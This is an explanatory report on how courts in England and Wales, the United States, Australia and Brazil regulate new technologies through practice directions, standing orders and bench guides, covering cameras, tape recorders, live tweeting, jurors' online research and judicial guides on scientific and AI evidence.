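# How courts have regulated new technologies through internal guidance, and lessons for AI

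## What internal court guidance is and what force it has

Internal court guidance means the instructions and advice that judges write for their own courts, as opposed to the laws that a legislature passes. A chief justice may tell lawyers how to file documents. A trial judge may post requirements for anyone who appears in that judge's courtroom, and a training body may publish a handbook to help judges understand DNA evidence. Most of this material concerns routine matters like page limits and deadlines, but judges have also used it when a new technology reached the courts before any statute dealt with it. They did so with cameras and tape recorders, electronic documents, video hearings during the Covid-19 pandemic, and, from 2023, generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request).

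The binding force of internal court guidance depends on who wrote it, under what power, and sometimes on whether the person concerned knew about it.

### Who can make rules for a court

A legislature can set court procedure by statute, and judges must follow it. Legislators rarely want to decide details such as how many days a defendant has to file a form, so they often leave them to a rule committee, a standing body that drafts formal rules of court. The UK Parliament did this for England and Wales in the *Civil Procedure Act 1997*, which created the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. The equivalent committee in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, started with ten seats under the *Civil Procedure Act 2005*, eight for judges and magistrates and two for practising lawyers.

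The head of a court can also issue instructions to everyone who uses that court, and in some countries a single judge can do so for their own cases. Neither needs a vote by legislators. These instructions, together with the advice that judicial bodies write for judges, make up internal guidance, which comes in three main kinds.

A practice direction, called a practice note in much of Australia, is a document in which a senior judge or a court tells court users how to conduct their cases. On 26 March 2020, for example, the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, made a practice direction that imposed a 90-day pause on claims to repossess homes and land because of Covid-19. The Court of Appeal soon reviewed it in *Arkin v Marshall & Anr* (2020).

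A standing order, common in the United States, is an instruction from a single judge or court that applies to every case before that judge or court. In a survey of other judges' orders, Barker (2024), a federal trial judge in Texas, found one that reads, "Any brief with more than 10 footnotes will be stricken."

Bench guidance is advice for judges, such as a bench book, a reference manual, a model jury instruction or a policy on their own use of AI. A well-known example is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, first published in 1994 by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts.

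### How a practice direction gets its force in England and Wales

English judges ran the procedure of their own courts long before a statute gave them any rules. Lawyers call this an inherent power, meaning one that a court has because it is a court. The Court of Appeal set out the history in *Secretary of State for Communities & Local Government v Bovale Ltd* (2009). During the nineteenth century Parliament gave written rules of court the force of statute, but soon after the Judicature Act of 1875 judges resumed using their older power alongside the rules. The rules later became statutory instruments, which are legislation that someone other than Parliament makes under an Act and that Parliament can annul. Judges also issued practice directions, which had no such backing, and where the two conflicted the rule prevailed.

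For a long time, there was little control over who could issue a direction. The judges in *Bovale* picked a 1971 volume of law reports at random and found, in its first seven pages, directions from five office-holders, one of them a registrar who did not mention anyone else's agreement. County courts, which hear most ordinary civil claims, also wrote their own local directions. Parliament addressed this in section 5 of the 1997 Act, which originally required the Lord Chancellor, then both a government minister and a judge, to approve county court directions. In the High Court, senior judges continued to issue directions under the inherent power.

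The Lord Chancellor stopped being a judge under the reforms of 2005. The official notes to the *Constitutional Reform Act 2005* explain that the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, would now give directions, generally with the Lord Chancellor's agreement. Parliament rewrote section 5 to reflect this. Under a schedule to the 2005 Act headed *Powers to give directions*, the Lord Chief Justice or a judge he or she nominates normally makes the direction, and the Lord Chancellor must either agree or give written reasons for refusing. A direction made outside that procedure needs the approval of both the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor. The nominee for the civil courts is the Master of the Rolls, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Directions* page, and by custom the rule committee considers a draft before the Master of the Rolls issues it.

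Under the current section 5 of the *Civil Procedure Act 1997*, a direction does not need the Lord Chancellor's approval so far as it consists of guidance on applying or interpreting the law, or on making judicial decisions. The Lord Chancellor can still block a direction that sets a new filing procedure.

*Bovale* began when Mr Justice Collins decided that the procedure for one type of planning case was unsuitable. He led the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to decisions of public bodies. In these planning cases, the practice direction gave a government department 21 days to file its evidence, and the rules did not require it to file a defence. In a judgment of September 2008, Collins announced that departments should generally serve their evidence within ten weeks, along with written grounds for resisting the claim. A department that did not might face extra costs and have to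 submit its written argument first.

The Court of Appeal held that he could not do this. The rules have the force of delegated legislation, so no judge can change them for all cases, whether by a judgment or by a practice direction. Practice directions bind the judges of the court they cover, so Collins could not drop one because he disliked it. A judge may still depart from normal procedure in a particular case for reasons specific to it. Two of the three appeal judges accepted that where rules and directions leave a gap, a court may lay down a procedure in its judgment without anyone's permission. The third, Lord Justice Stanley Burnton, read the statute more literally, and on his reading procedural directions in a judgment would count as practice directions too. The majority ranked court guides, such as the Commercial Court Guide, below practice directions, saying that a guide may explain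 how rules and directions work but should not direct anybody.

A practice direction can set a rule aside only if a rule gives it that power. Rule 51.2 does so for pilot schemes, and the 2020 freeze on repossessions relied on it. A receiver trying to recover a farm property in Hertfordshire objected that a nationwide halt was not a pilot. The Court of Appeal disagreed on 11 May 2020, reasoning that the freeze would show whether a similar halt would be useful if the pandemic peaked again. It also rejected arguments based on the emergency legislation and the right to a fair hearing. Crampin and Petrenko report in *The Scope of PD 51 Z* that every challenge to the direction's validity failed. The court read "pilot" generously, since its only evidence of the direction's purpose was the direction's own opening paragraph, which it accepted. A senior judge who acts in an emergency and states the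 purpose in the text therefore has considerable latitude.

### The United States, Australia and Brazil

US federal courts operate under national rules, local rules and the orders of individual judges. The Supreme Court issues national rules of procedure under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, and these have "the force and effect of law", according to the U.S. Courts' *How the Rulemaking Process Works*. A proposed rule goes through at least seven stages, including a public comment period of normally six months and a final period of at least seven months in which Congress can reject it. The whole process usually takes two to three years, according to the judiciary's *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public*. Under Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each federal district can add local rules by a majority vote of its judges, after public notice and comment. The same rule lets an individual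 judge regulate practice without a vote or public comment, as long as the judge's orders are consistent with federal law and the local rules. But a judge may not penalise anyone for breaking such an order unless that person had actual notice of it in the particular case. Barker stresses that a standing order has no enforceable effect if it is only posted on a website. Even so, in February 2023 Barker found that 434 of 603 active district judges, or 72%, had at least one standing order.

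Australian practice notes are closer to the English model but need fewer signatures. The Chief Justice of the Federal Court issues them under the court's inherent power, on the advice of its judges, according to the court's *Overview of the National Practice Notes*. They take effect on the day of issue and apply, as far as practicable, to cases already under way. In New South Wales the power comes from statute. Section 15 of the 2005 Act lets the senior judicial officer of a court issue practice notes "subject to rules of court", which puts them below the rules, as in England. The section also applies to practice notes the part of the state's Interpretation Act that governs rules of court, which covers publication and allows either house of parliament to disallow them.

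Brazil's National Council of Justice can issue binding rules for the courts. A 2004 constitutional amendment created the council, which oversees court administration and has fifteen members, most of them judges. Article 103-B of the constitution lets it issue either binding regulations or recommendations. Its binding resolutions apply to every court in the country except the Supreme Federal Tribunal, and individual courts don't have to adopt them first. The council has used this power for many administrative subjects, including judges' use of AI. Texts issued within the English or American judiciary usually rank below the formal rules, but the council's binding resolutions work much more like legislation.

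### Soft law and hard law

Soft law usually means norms that guide conduct without the full binding force of hard law, that is, statutes and formal rules. Internal guidance falls at many points between the two, and a document's title is little help in placing it. Barker treated a judge's words as an order only where they were imperative, such as "must" or "do not", and found orders in documents whose titles did not suggest them. For example, a New Jersey federal court's "Judicial Preferences" bans emailing filings without the consent of a judge's chambers. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that any district-wide "policy" that controls practice is in effect a local rule, and that judges must make it by the local-rule procedure.

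The table runs roughly from soft to hard. The order is approximate, because it mixes two countries.

| Text | Who decides | Outside check | If a party ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's stated preference (US) | One judge | None | No formal consequence |
| Standing order on a website (US) | One judge | None in advance | No penalty without actual notice in the case |
| Court guide (England and Wales) | Senior judges | Lord Chancellor has no role | Any penalty comes from the rules it explains |
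| Practice direction (England and Wales) | Master of the Rolls | Lord Chancellor must agree | Extra costs, or at worst loss of the claim |
| Local rule (US) | Majority of a district's judges | Public comment; regional judicial council can strike it out | Enforceable without individual notice |
| National rules of procedure (both) | Rule committee; in the US, the Supreme Court on committees' advice | Parliament or Congress can reject them | Enforceable as law |

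The legal force of guidance can differ from its influence in practice. A lawyer will probably follow a judge's stated preference whether or not it is binding, because that judge will decide the case. A practice direction binds even litigants who have never read it, and who may therefore not follow it.

### Why judges take this route, and the case against it

Speed is the clearest reason. The freeze on repossessions took effect the day after the Master of the Rolls made it, and an amendment exempting claims against trespassers followed within four weeks. National rules in the United States cannot normally be made that quickly, although the committees can shorten the process when the need is urgent. Collins gave the same reason in 2008. He agreed that changes of practice should ideally go to the rule committee, but said this "sometimes takes rather longer than one would hope".

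Judicial independence matters as well. Governments are often parties to litigation, as in *Bovale*, and judges do not want a litigant to control how they hear cases. The majority in *Bovale* thought Parliament could not have meant judges to seek outside approval before delivering a judgment. It pointed to the exemption for guidance on legal interpretation and decision-making as a sign that Parliament respected judicial independence.

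Internal guidance is also easy to revise or withdraw, which is useful when nobody knows how a technology will look in two years. The 2020 freeze had an expiry date. In October 2016 the Federal Court of Australia replaced 60 practice notes and administrative notices with a new national set and scheduled a 12-month review for most of the general notes, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Review of Federal Court Practice Notes* (2017). The Local Court of New South Wales started its main civil practice note in March 2011 and kept reissuing and amending it, as the version in the NSW Government Gazette of June 2022 shows. But the ability to revise guidance helps only if courts use it. The committee that drafted the US rules hoped in 1985 that district courts would set up procedures for reviewing single judges' standing orders. Nearly forty years later, Barker found one court with a local rule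 setting up such a procedure, and no court with a full archive of expired orders.

The oldest objection to internal guidance is that nobody votes on it. Lady Justice Hale, later president of the UK Supreme Court, wrote around the end of 2000, in a passage that *Bovale* quotes, that practice directions "go through no democratic process at all". She drew on the legal scholar J. A. Jolowicz, who thought courts could properly regulate their own procedure and fill gaps in the rules but should not legislate. Most disputes over internal guidance are about where that line falls. A limit on footnotes is plainly procedural. A 90-day halt to every repossession in the country is procedural in form, but it kept owners and lenders from recovering property. The Lord Chancellor's role since 2005 partly meets the objection, because a minister now answers to Parliament for most directions, but Parliament still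 does not examine them. Another concern is that the Master of the Rolls, who imposed the halt, also heads the civil side of the court that upheld it, though the Chancellor of the High Court presided in that case.

Courts often consult little before issuing guidance. The Court of Appeal remarked that the 2020 freeze "came out of nowhere", which excused the receiver's lawyers for raising their main argument late. Before his 2008 ruling, Collins had told lawyers about his new approach in a message to the planning bar's association, and the Court of Appeal called a private communication to one group of court users inappropriate. The fault lies more with particular judges than with guidance as a method. The Federal Court of Australia says it consults extensively with its judges, the legal profession and other court users before it issues a practice note.

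Variation between courts is harder to fix, because it follows from letting each judge decide. Barker found that the same kind of motion might face no page limit before one federal judge and a fifteen-page limit before another. Orders on generative AI vary in the same way. Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier* contrasts an Ohio judge who prohibits its use in preparing filings with a California judge who relies on the ordinary duty to check what one signs. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in the judges' journal *Judicature*, objects that lawyers must now find out which order governs each case or risk sanctions, and argues for consistent court-wide rules adopted after public comment. The US judiciary's long-range plan of 1995 supported local rules and standing orders because they allow courts to experiment, though it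 also warned against "balkanization". Variation is hardest on litigants in person, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. Two-thirds of the US district courts whose judges had standing orders did not mention those orders in their guidance for such litigants.

### How to tell whether guidance worked

The first test is timing, because judges defend internal guidance mainly by its speed. The response lag is the time from when a technology reaches the public, or from the first recorded problem, to the first guidance, the first revision and the first binding rule. The lag depends heavily on the starting point. The first US standing order on generative AI came three days after a newspaper reported that a lawyer had cited invented cases, but six months after ChatGPT's release.

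Evidence of compliance with court guidance is usually poor. A court can count the declarations that lawyers file about their use of AI, but not the lawyers who used AI without declaring it. Where guidance carries no penalty, there may be no record of breaches at all.

People can also follow guidance perfectly without the problem shrinking, so compliance and effect need to be measured separately. Raw counts are a misleading measure of effect, because judges will find more fabricated citations (references to cases that do not exist) once they start looking for them, and a rising total may also reflect wider use of AI software. Comparing the results with those of similar courts that issued no guidance would give much better evidence, but courts seldom do this.

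A court's revisions to its guidance show whether judges used the flexibility they claimed. Guidance may go unchanged because the court neglected it, or because its drafters used terms general enough to outlast the product that prompted it. An early amendment can correct a problem in the original text, as the exemption for trespass claims did in 2020.

Replacement by harder law is the most ambiguous sign. Sometimes the softer version serves as a trial run. The English civil rules, for example, now cover a procedure for reopening finished appeals that the Court of Appeal first sketched in a judgment. Sometimes a legislature or rule committee steps in because people ignored the softer text. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two texts to see how much of the original wording survived.

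## Cameras, tape recorders and phones in court, 1925 to 2015

English judges have never had much say over courtroom photography, because Parliament dealt with it by statute. Newspapers began using easily portable cameras around the turn of the twentieth century, and photographers took them into court, mostly to photograph scandalous trials and society divorces. Section 41 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1925* made it an offence to take, or try to take, a photograph in court of a judge, juror, witness or party, or to publish one. It also covers portraits and sketches made in court for publication.

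The 1925 ban was worded broadly enough to cover later cameras, including those in mobile phones. In April 2003 a police officer saw a man in the public gallery of Merthyr Tydfil Crown Court photograph a defendant with a mobile phone. The judge fined him £250 for contempt, according to Press Gazette's *The use of cameras in court* (2003). The ban has no exception for a judge's permission, so courts that wanted cameras needed Parliament to change the law. The Crime and Courts Act 2013 allowed ministers to lift the ban in particular circumstances. The Court of Appeal can now broadcast its hearings, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain looks at lifting courts' photos ban* (2023). In 2023 the UK government asked whether the ban was still fit for purpose.

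Judges had more room with tape recorders, where Parliament left the decision to them, and most room with Twitter, which no statute covered.

### Tape recorders and the promise of a practice direction

In 1981 the House of Commons debated a government bill on contempt of court, the offence of interfering with the administration of justice. One clause made it contempt to use a tape recorder in court without the judge's permission. The clause followed the advice of an earlier official inquiry, the Phillimore committee, which had no objection in principle to recorders but worried that recordings were more dramatic than shorthand notes and that people might tamper with them.

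Many MPs thought this too strict. At the committee stage on 14 May 1981, members of both main parties favoured letting people record without asking. Sir Michael Havers, the Attorney-General and the government's chief legal adviser, avoided defeat by promising to reconsider. He came back without an amendment, so the opposition proposed its own. It would have let anyone use a recorder in open court, but broadcasting the recording would still have been contempt. Hansard's *Use of Tape Recorders (No. 2)*, the official record of the debate, gives the arguments in full.

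Supporters of the amendment saw a recorder as a cheaper and more accurate form of shorthand. Christopher Price, a Labour MP who had led the campaign, argued that reporters needed recorders most when lawyers read documents aloud at speed. He thought some of the resistance came from shorthand writers, and he quoted a letter from one of them warning of "industrial action throughout the courts". Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative barrister, replied that judges already gave permission whenever a request was sensible, so there was no need for a right.

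Havers had a better argument than the cost of change, which was that if people had to ask permission to record, the judge and both sides would know that somebody was recording. Courts keep witnesses outside until their turn so that they cannot change their evidence to fit what others have said, and a cassette would make it easy to tell them what had been said. He also pointed to the recent trial of the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe, which 84 journalists had attended, many of them from abroad. With an unrestricted right to record, they could have played selected passages on foreign radio stations that people in Britain could hear.

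Havers offered practice directions from the most senior judges instead of a right. He had spoken to the Lord Chief Justice that day and read out the judge's proposed wording, that judges "should in proper cases treat applications to use tape recorders in court sympathetically". Price asked what a "proper" case was. Havers answered that he and the Lord Chief Justice had settled the phrase "rather speedily at lunchtime" and that the word might not be necessary. Keith Best, a Conservative who wanted a looser rule, expected very few judges to welcome recorders if the matter was left to them. The House rejected the amendment by 150 votes to 96.

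The resulting law, section 9 of the *Contempt of Court Act 1981*, requires a person to get the court's leave to use a recorder or bring one into court for use. Playing the recording to the public is contempt, as is breaking any condition the judge attached to that leave. A reporter with permission could therefore use a tape to check quotations but could not put it on the radio.

The Lord Chief Justice and the heads of the other senior divisions issued the promised direction on 19 November 1981, six months after the committee debate. Hansard (1981) records that the Home Office sent its own guidance to magistrates' and coroners' courts. By early December the Lord Chancellor had extended the direction to the county courts.

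Price then tested the direction by applying, as a journalist, to record an appeal in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The court refused both him and the parties, and told him that the direction did not apply there. According to Hansard, when he complained in Parliament, the Solicitor General said that every court kept complete discretion and that a practice direction must not restrict it. He added that the House of Lords was so small that it had no need to give itself a direction. MPs had given up a statutory right in exchange for a direction that the highest court did not have to follow.

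We do not know how the other courts used their discretion. In January 1983 Price asked how often judges had allowed or refused recorders. The Attorney-General replied that nobody kept records and that he knew of one complaint since the Act (Hansard, 1983). One complaint in about a year and a half could mean that judges usually allowed recorders, but it could equally mean that few people asked. The courts could have settled the matter by having clerks keep a tally.

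Havers had presented the arrangement to MPs as one that leaned towards allowing recording, but the direction's later wording is less generous. The version in the Criminal Practice Directions 2015, published by The National Archives, describes the judge's discretion as "unlimited" and lists considerations that may be relevant: whether the applicant reasonably needs a recording, whether someone might use it to brief witnesses, and whether the machine would disturb the hearing or worry a witness. It does not include the word "sympathetically", and it gives judges good reasons to refuse but nothing that favours agreeing.

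### Twitter and the Assange hearings

In December 2010 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, applied for bail in London, and reporters wanted to cover the hearings live on Twitter. On 14 December Howard Riddle, the judge at Westminster magistrates' court, allowed it, but Mr Justice Ouseley did not when the case reached the High Court a few days later. *Twitter in the Court* (Ramasastry, 2010) traces the guidance that followed to this disagreement.

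Lord Judge, then Lord Chief Justice, issued interim guidance on 20 December, six days after Riddle's decision. He could act that quickly because no statute prohibited typing in court, although taking photographs was an offence and recording sound needed permission. Phones stayed off only by custom. The guidance let anyone in court apply, formally or through court staff, to switch on a phone or small laptop and send text. The judge had to consider whether live reporting might interfere with the proper administration of justice. UK Human Rights Blog's *Permission to tweet in court to be decided on case by case basis* (2010) reproduces the main paragraphs and comments that they reflected the existing legal position.

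Lord Judge saw two main dangers, both greatest in criminal trials. Somebody could use live reports to tell a waiting witness what earlier witnesses had said. Havers had the same worry about cassettes in 1981. A juror could come across online reports of evidence that the judge had ruled out.

Lord Judge consulted judges, ministers, prosecutors, both branches of the legal profession, press bodies and members of the public, and the final guidance came out on 14 December 2011, exactly a year after Riddle's decision. The interim guidance had required journalists to ask permission before typing. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Guidance* (2011) told judges to presume that a media representative or "legal commentator" posed no danger, so reporters no longer had to ask. Members of the public still had to apply. The Judicial Office's *Lord Chief Justice extends Live Text-Based Communication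 from Court* (2011) describes the new rule for journalists as the main change.

The judge in each case could still forbid live text, or limit it to the press if too many devices might distract people or interfere with the court's own recording equipment. Lord Judge did not define "legal commentator", which left it unclear whether a law student with a blog had to ask permission. Havers had seen this difficulty in 1981. His scheme required everyone to apply, and he considered it an advantage that nobody would need to decide who was a reporter.

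By 2015 a reporter with a smartphone in an English criminal court was carrying one device under three sets of rules.

| Use of the phone | Where the rule came from | What the reporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a photograph | Statute of 1925 | Nothing would help, since no judge could allow it |
| Recording sound | Statute of 1981, with a practice direction on when to agree | Get the judge's permission, and never play the recording to the public |
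| Posting live text | Judicial guidance of 2011, later a practice direction | Start typing, unless the judge had forbidden it |

Lord Judge had described his text as guidance "and not a Practice Direction", but by 2015 it was part of the Criminal Practice Directions, with its general principles and advice on permission kept almost word for word. By then there was also a formal rule, rule 16.9 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2014*, which set out how to apply to record sound or communicate electronically where the court can give permission. The rule committee left the reasons for granting permission to the judges' text.

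Judges seem to have found the wording workable, since so much of it survived. Under the 2022 *Reporters Charter* from HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, reporters may still post live text without asking. Neither fact shows whether live reporting ever reached a waiting witness or a juror, and the guidance included no arrangement for collecting such cases.

### Two American experiments with cameras

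In the United States, the federal courts regulated cameras through a formal rule in criminal cases and judge-made policy in other cases. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has prohibited photography and broadcasting in criminal proceedings since 1946. In 1972 the Judicial Conference of the United States, the body of senior judges that sets policy for the federal courts, added a ban to the code of conduct for judges that also covered civil cases. For nearly two decades, allowing cameras in a civil trial was therefore a question of judicial ethics.

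State courts, by contrast, began to let broadcasters in from the mid-1970s, some of them as an experiment. In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that television cameras at a criminal trial did not in themselves deny the defendant due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. That left each court system to decide whether to allow cameras.

Media organisations petitioned the Judicial Conference in 1983 to change its policy, and the Conference refused in 1984. The federal courts' own *History of Cameras in Courts* records that Chief Justice William Rehnquist appointed another committee in October 1988, and that in September 1990, seven years after the petition, the Conference struck the ban from the code of conduct and approved an experiment. The English judges took only six days to allow Twitter, but that was a narrower change because it only let people type.

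The first pilot ran from July 1991 to December 1994 in six trial courts and two appeals courts that had volunteered. It covered only civil cases. Broadcasters applied to film a case and the judge decided. A trial court could normally have one television camera and one stills camera. Photographers had to keep jurors out of shot, and news organisations had to share footage when several wanted it.

Johnson and Krafka (1994), in *Electronic Media Coverage of Federal Civil Proceedings*, evaluated the first two years for the Federal Judicial Center. The media applied to cover 257 cases. Judges approved 186 requests and refused 42, an approval rate of 82%. Most of the remaining cases ended before the judge ruled on the request. Broadcasters and photographers covered 147 cases. In another 11 approved cases, the media did not attend, usually because a bigger story had broken.

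The researchers surveyed judges in the pilot courts before the pilot began and again after a year. On average, the judges were neutral about cameras at first and became more favourable with experience. Judges and lawyers who had taken part in a filmed case generally reported little or no effect on the participants or courtroom decorum. Evening news programmes mostly used the footage as a backdrop to a reporter's narration and told viewers little about how the legal process works, although broadcasters often cited public education as a benefit of cameras.

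Johnson and Krafka acknowledged that they had measured what judges and lawyers thought cameras did to witnesses and jurors, not the actual effects. Measuring those would have meant comparing how witnesses and jurors behaved in filmed and unfilmed cases, and the pilot courts had too few cases of high media interest. They also did not survey witnesses or jurors, although these were the people at the centre of the dispute. They argued that a witness who has never been in court may be nervous for many reasons and could wrongly blame the camera, which is a fair point about first-time witnesses. The researchers relied instead on studies from state courts, where most participants thought cameras did little or no harm to jurors or witnesses.

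The Conference stopped the experiment anyway. *The End of the Pilot Program Is Upon Us* (2015), by Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for more open federal courts, dates that decision to 1994. It also reports that in March 1996 the Conference let each circuit, a regional group of federal courts under one appeals court, set its own rules.

In September 2010 the Conference authorised another trial under much tighter conditions. The courts would operate the cameras themselves, and both the judge and every party had to consent. Participating courts had to amend their local rules if necessary, according to the U.S. Courts announcement. All 94 federal district courts were invited, and 14 volunteered. The pilot ran from July 2011 to July 2015. Court staff checked each recording for stray shots of jurors and then sent it for posting on the judiciary's website, typically within 24 hours.

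*Video Recording Courtroom Proceedings in United States District Courts* (Johnson, Krafka and Stienstra, 2016) found that 64 judges had offered parties the chance to record, and 33 of them ended up with a recording. The pilot produced 158 recordings in four years, or about three per court per year, compared with roughly nine filmed cases per court per year in the earlier pilot. Recordings and cases are not quite the same unit, but the fall is large, and the need for everyone's consent is the most likely reason. A third of the judges with recording experience suggested loosening that requirement. The courts' central administration spent close to $990,000, or about $6,300 a recording, though some of that bought equipment the courts could keep using.

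The most common reasons parties gave for saying no were a wish to keep business or medical information confidential and a dislike of publicity. Few mentioned the traditional objections, that cameras distract people or damage the dignity of the court. Many gave no reason at all.

Most judges in the pilot courts thought recording had little or no effect on witnesses, jurors, lawyers or judges, and most lawyers who had taken part agreed. Almost three-quarters of those lawyers favoured recording. But about a third of the judges thought it distracted witnesses to a moderate or great extent, and judges with an opinion were evenly split on whether it made lawyers more theatrical.

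In March 2016 the Judicial Conference kept the ban. The reason given in a committee report was that trials were already stressful for everyone in them, and cameras would probably add to the stress and in many cases affect how witnesses behaved (New Jersey 101.5, *Judges give negative reviews to cameras in courts project*). Of the participating judges, 49% favoured televising proceedings, and a majority would have allowed recording if the Conference had authorised it (Associated Press, *Judges give negative reviews to cameras in courts project*).

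The Conference's evidence was weaker than the percentages suggest, so it is not clear that the Conference ignored it. All the participants were volunteers, so Johnson and colleagues expected their views to be more favourable than average. The consent requirement also excluded the hardest cases, because a party with an anxious witness could refuse, or could agree and ask to leave that witness's testimony out. The finding of little harm is therefore weak evidence about a rule that would allow cameras over somebody's objection. The claim that cameras would change testimony "in many instances" was also poorly supported. A third of judges reported distracted witnesses, but nobody had measured the effect on testimony.

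The committee itself had chosen a design with no comparison, a weakness already known from 1994. A simpler form of comparison might have been possible, for example by choosing at random which of several consenting cases to record. Without one, the Conference could look at a mostly favourable report and still say that the case for change was unproven, and it could do the same after any similar pilot.

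As a result, camera rules differ from court to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts* found two appeals courts and three district courts that still allowed cameras, while most state courts allowed them under certain conditions. Rule 53 continued to bar them from federal criminal trials. In June 1994 a committee on the federal rules voted to publish for public comment a revision that would have removed the ban, but the ban remained.

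### Jurors who search online

Judges can see a phone in the public gallery, but they cannot supervise a juror who looks up the defendant at home. They have therefore mostly relied on telling jurors not to do it.

In England and Wales, the Criminal Practice Directions 2015 set out what a judge should tell jurors once they are sworn in. Jurors must try the case only on the evidence and ignore media reports. They must not search the internet for matters related to the trial, the issues or the parties, or discuss the case with outsiders, including through Facebook or Twitter. A juror who is worried about another juror's conduct should tell the judge at once, because it may be too late to put things right after the trial. The directions also encourage judges to repeat these instructions at the end of the court day, particularly once the jury has retired to consider its verdict.

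The law presumes that jurors understand and follow their instructions. In *Taylor*, a 2013 appeal that the directions quote, the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, reasoned that courts must assume this because to conclude otherwise would "underrate the integrity of the system of trial by jury". The presumption is hard to avoid as a legal principle, since every verdict would otherwise be open to challenge, but it is not evidence of what jurors do at home.

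Judges also needed a procedure for when the instruction failed. The President of the Queen's Bench Division, one of the most senior English judges, issued a protocol on jury irregularities in November 2012. A practice direction replaced it, and a new version of that direction applied to juries sworn from 13 April 2015. Judges wrote these three texts in about two and a half years, revising them much faster than they ever revised the guidance on tape recorders.

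The 2015 version was issued because Parliament had added sections 20A to 20D to the Juries Act 1974. These made it a crime for a juror to research the case, share that research with other jurors, engage in other prohibited conduct, or disclose the jury's deliberations. A judge can also order a juror to hand over a phone and have a security officer search the juror for it. Refusing to surrender the phone is contempt of court.

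Under the 2015 direction, a judge who learns of a problem with a juror during the trial considers isolating the juror, consults the lawyers, secures any devices, and tries to establish the basic facts. The judge can then continue the trial, discharge the juror, or discharge the whole jury. A trial can continue as long as nine jurors remain. If the judge suspects one of the new offences and has not already dealt with the juror for contempt, they contact the Attorney General's Office so that it can consider a police investigation.

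Judges' instructions had not kept every juror offline, since a protocol was needed to deal with jurors' research. A lack of punishment cannot fully explain this, because jurors could get into serious trouble before 2015 too. The earlier version of the direction already dealt with passing a juror's details to the police, although the trial court first needed approval from a senior appeal judge, a step that the 2015 version removed.

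The statute made the prohibition definite. It applies to every juror in the country, however well the trial judge explained it, so a juror cannot argue that the judge's words left room for one quick search. Parliament also kept the judges' instruction, which jurors still hear at the start of every trial, so it seems to have been supporting the guidance more than correcting it.

It is hard to tell whether the threat of prosecution deters anyone, because of how courts learn about misconduct. According to the 2015 directions, cases often come to light when a former juror writes to the court, and by then the trial judge has no power to deal with them. A juror who searches alone and tells no one will probably never be counted. The list of things a judge must tell the jury includes the ban on internet searches but, oddly, not the fact that breaking it is now a crime.

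## Guides for judges on scientific and machine-made evidence, 1994 to 2026

Even jurors who decide a case only on the evidence depend on the judge to keep bad evidence out, which is hardest when the evidence is scientific. A prosecutor may offer a DNA profile, an ear print or a match from facial recognition software, and a judge who last studied science at school has to decide whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the evidence. Jurors may not catch the judge's mistakes. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, warns in *Expert evidence in criminal proceedings* that jurors may simply defer to the specialist, and that lawyers do not always question experts well enough to expose flaws in their methods.

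In the United States, the Supreme Court told federal judges how to do this screening in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It listed five things a judge might consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the formal requirements for expert testimony. Some states still use an older test based only on general acceptance. A judge who knows the five factors may still not know what error rate is normal for a DNA test, or whose opinion counts on ear prints.

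### The Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence

The federal courts' main guide to scientific evidence is the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, first published in 1994, which judges are free to ignore. The manual followed a 1990 report that called for better guidance for judges. The report came from an expert committee on the problems of the federal courts, which Congress had told the judiciary to set up in 1988, as Pielke (2026) recounts in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*.

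The Center produced the fourth edition, Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), jointly with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. A federal trial judge from Wyoming co-chaired the committee behind it, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). Specialists wrote the chapters, other experts reviewed them, and Justice Elena Kagan of the Supreme Court wrote a foreword. The book is 1,682 pages long, and the Center sends printed copies to federal judges.

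Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge in Massachusetts, described using the Manual "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me", in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026). This is useful but also risky, because lawyers cannot cross-examine a book that the judge reads in private as they could an expert witness. They can at least read the Manual themselves. Bexis (2026), who writes for the Drug and Device Law blog, calls the third edition the go-to guide for federal judges and says both sides cite it when they argue about Rule 702.

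New editions of the Manual followed in 2000, 2011 and December 2025. They added chapters as subjects reached the courts, such as engineering in 2000 and neuroscience in 2011. The Manual had no chapter on AI until the 2025 edition, although the FBI had run more than 390,000 facial recognition searches on federal and state databases between 2011 and 2019.

The Center could move faster outside the Manual. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, it published Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023). Two of the three later wrote the Manual's AI chapter. That chapter seems to have been delayed because every existing chapter was revised or rewritten for the same edition, the fourth. Releasing each chapter when it was ready would have given judges the AI material sooner.

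### What the fourth edition tells judges about AI

In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn that "the field will change before this reference guide goes to print", so they focus more on teaching judges which questions to ask than on particular products. A judge should ask what the designers built the system for and whether the party offering its output is using it for that purpose. The judge should also ask whether the jury will understand the system's limits, whether the evidence is authentic and reliable, and whether software has in effect made any part of a judicial decision.

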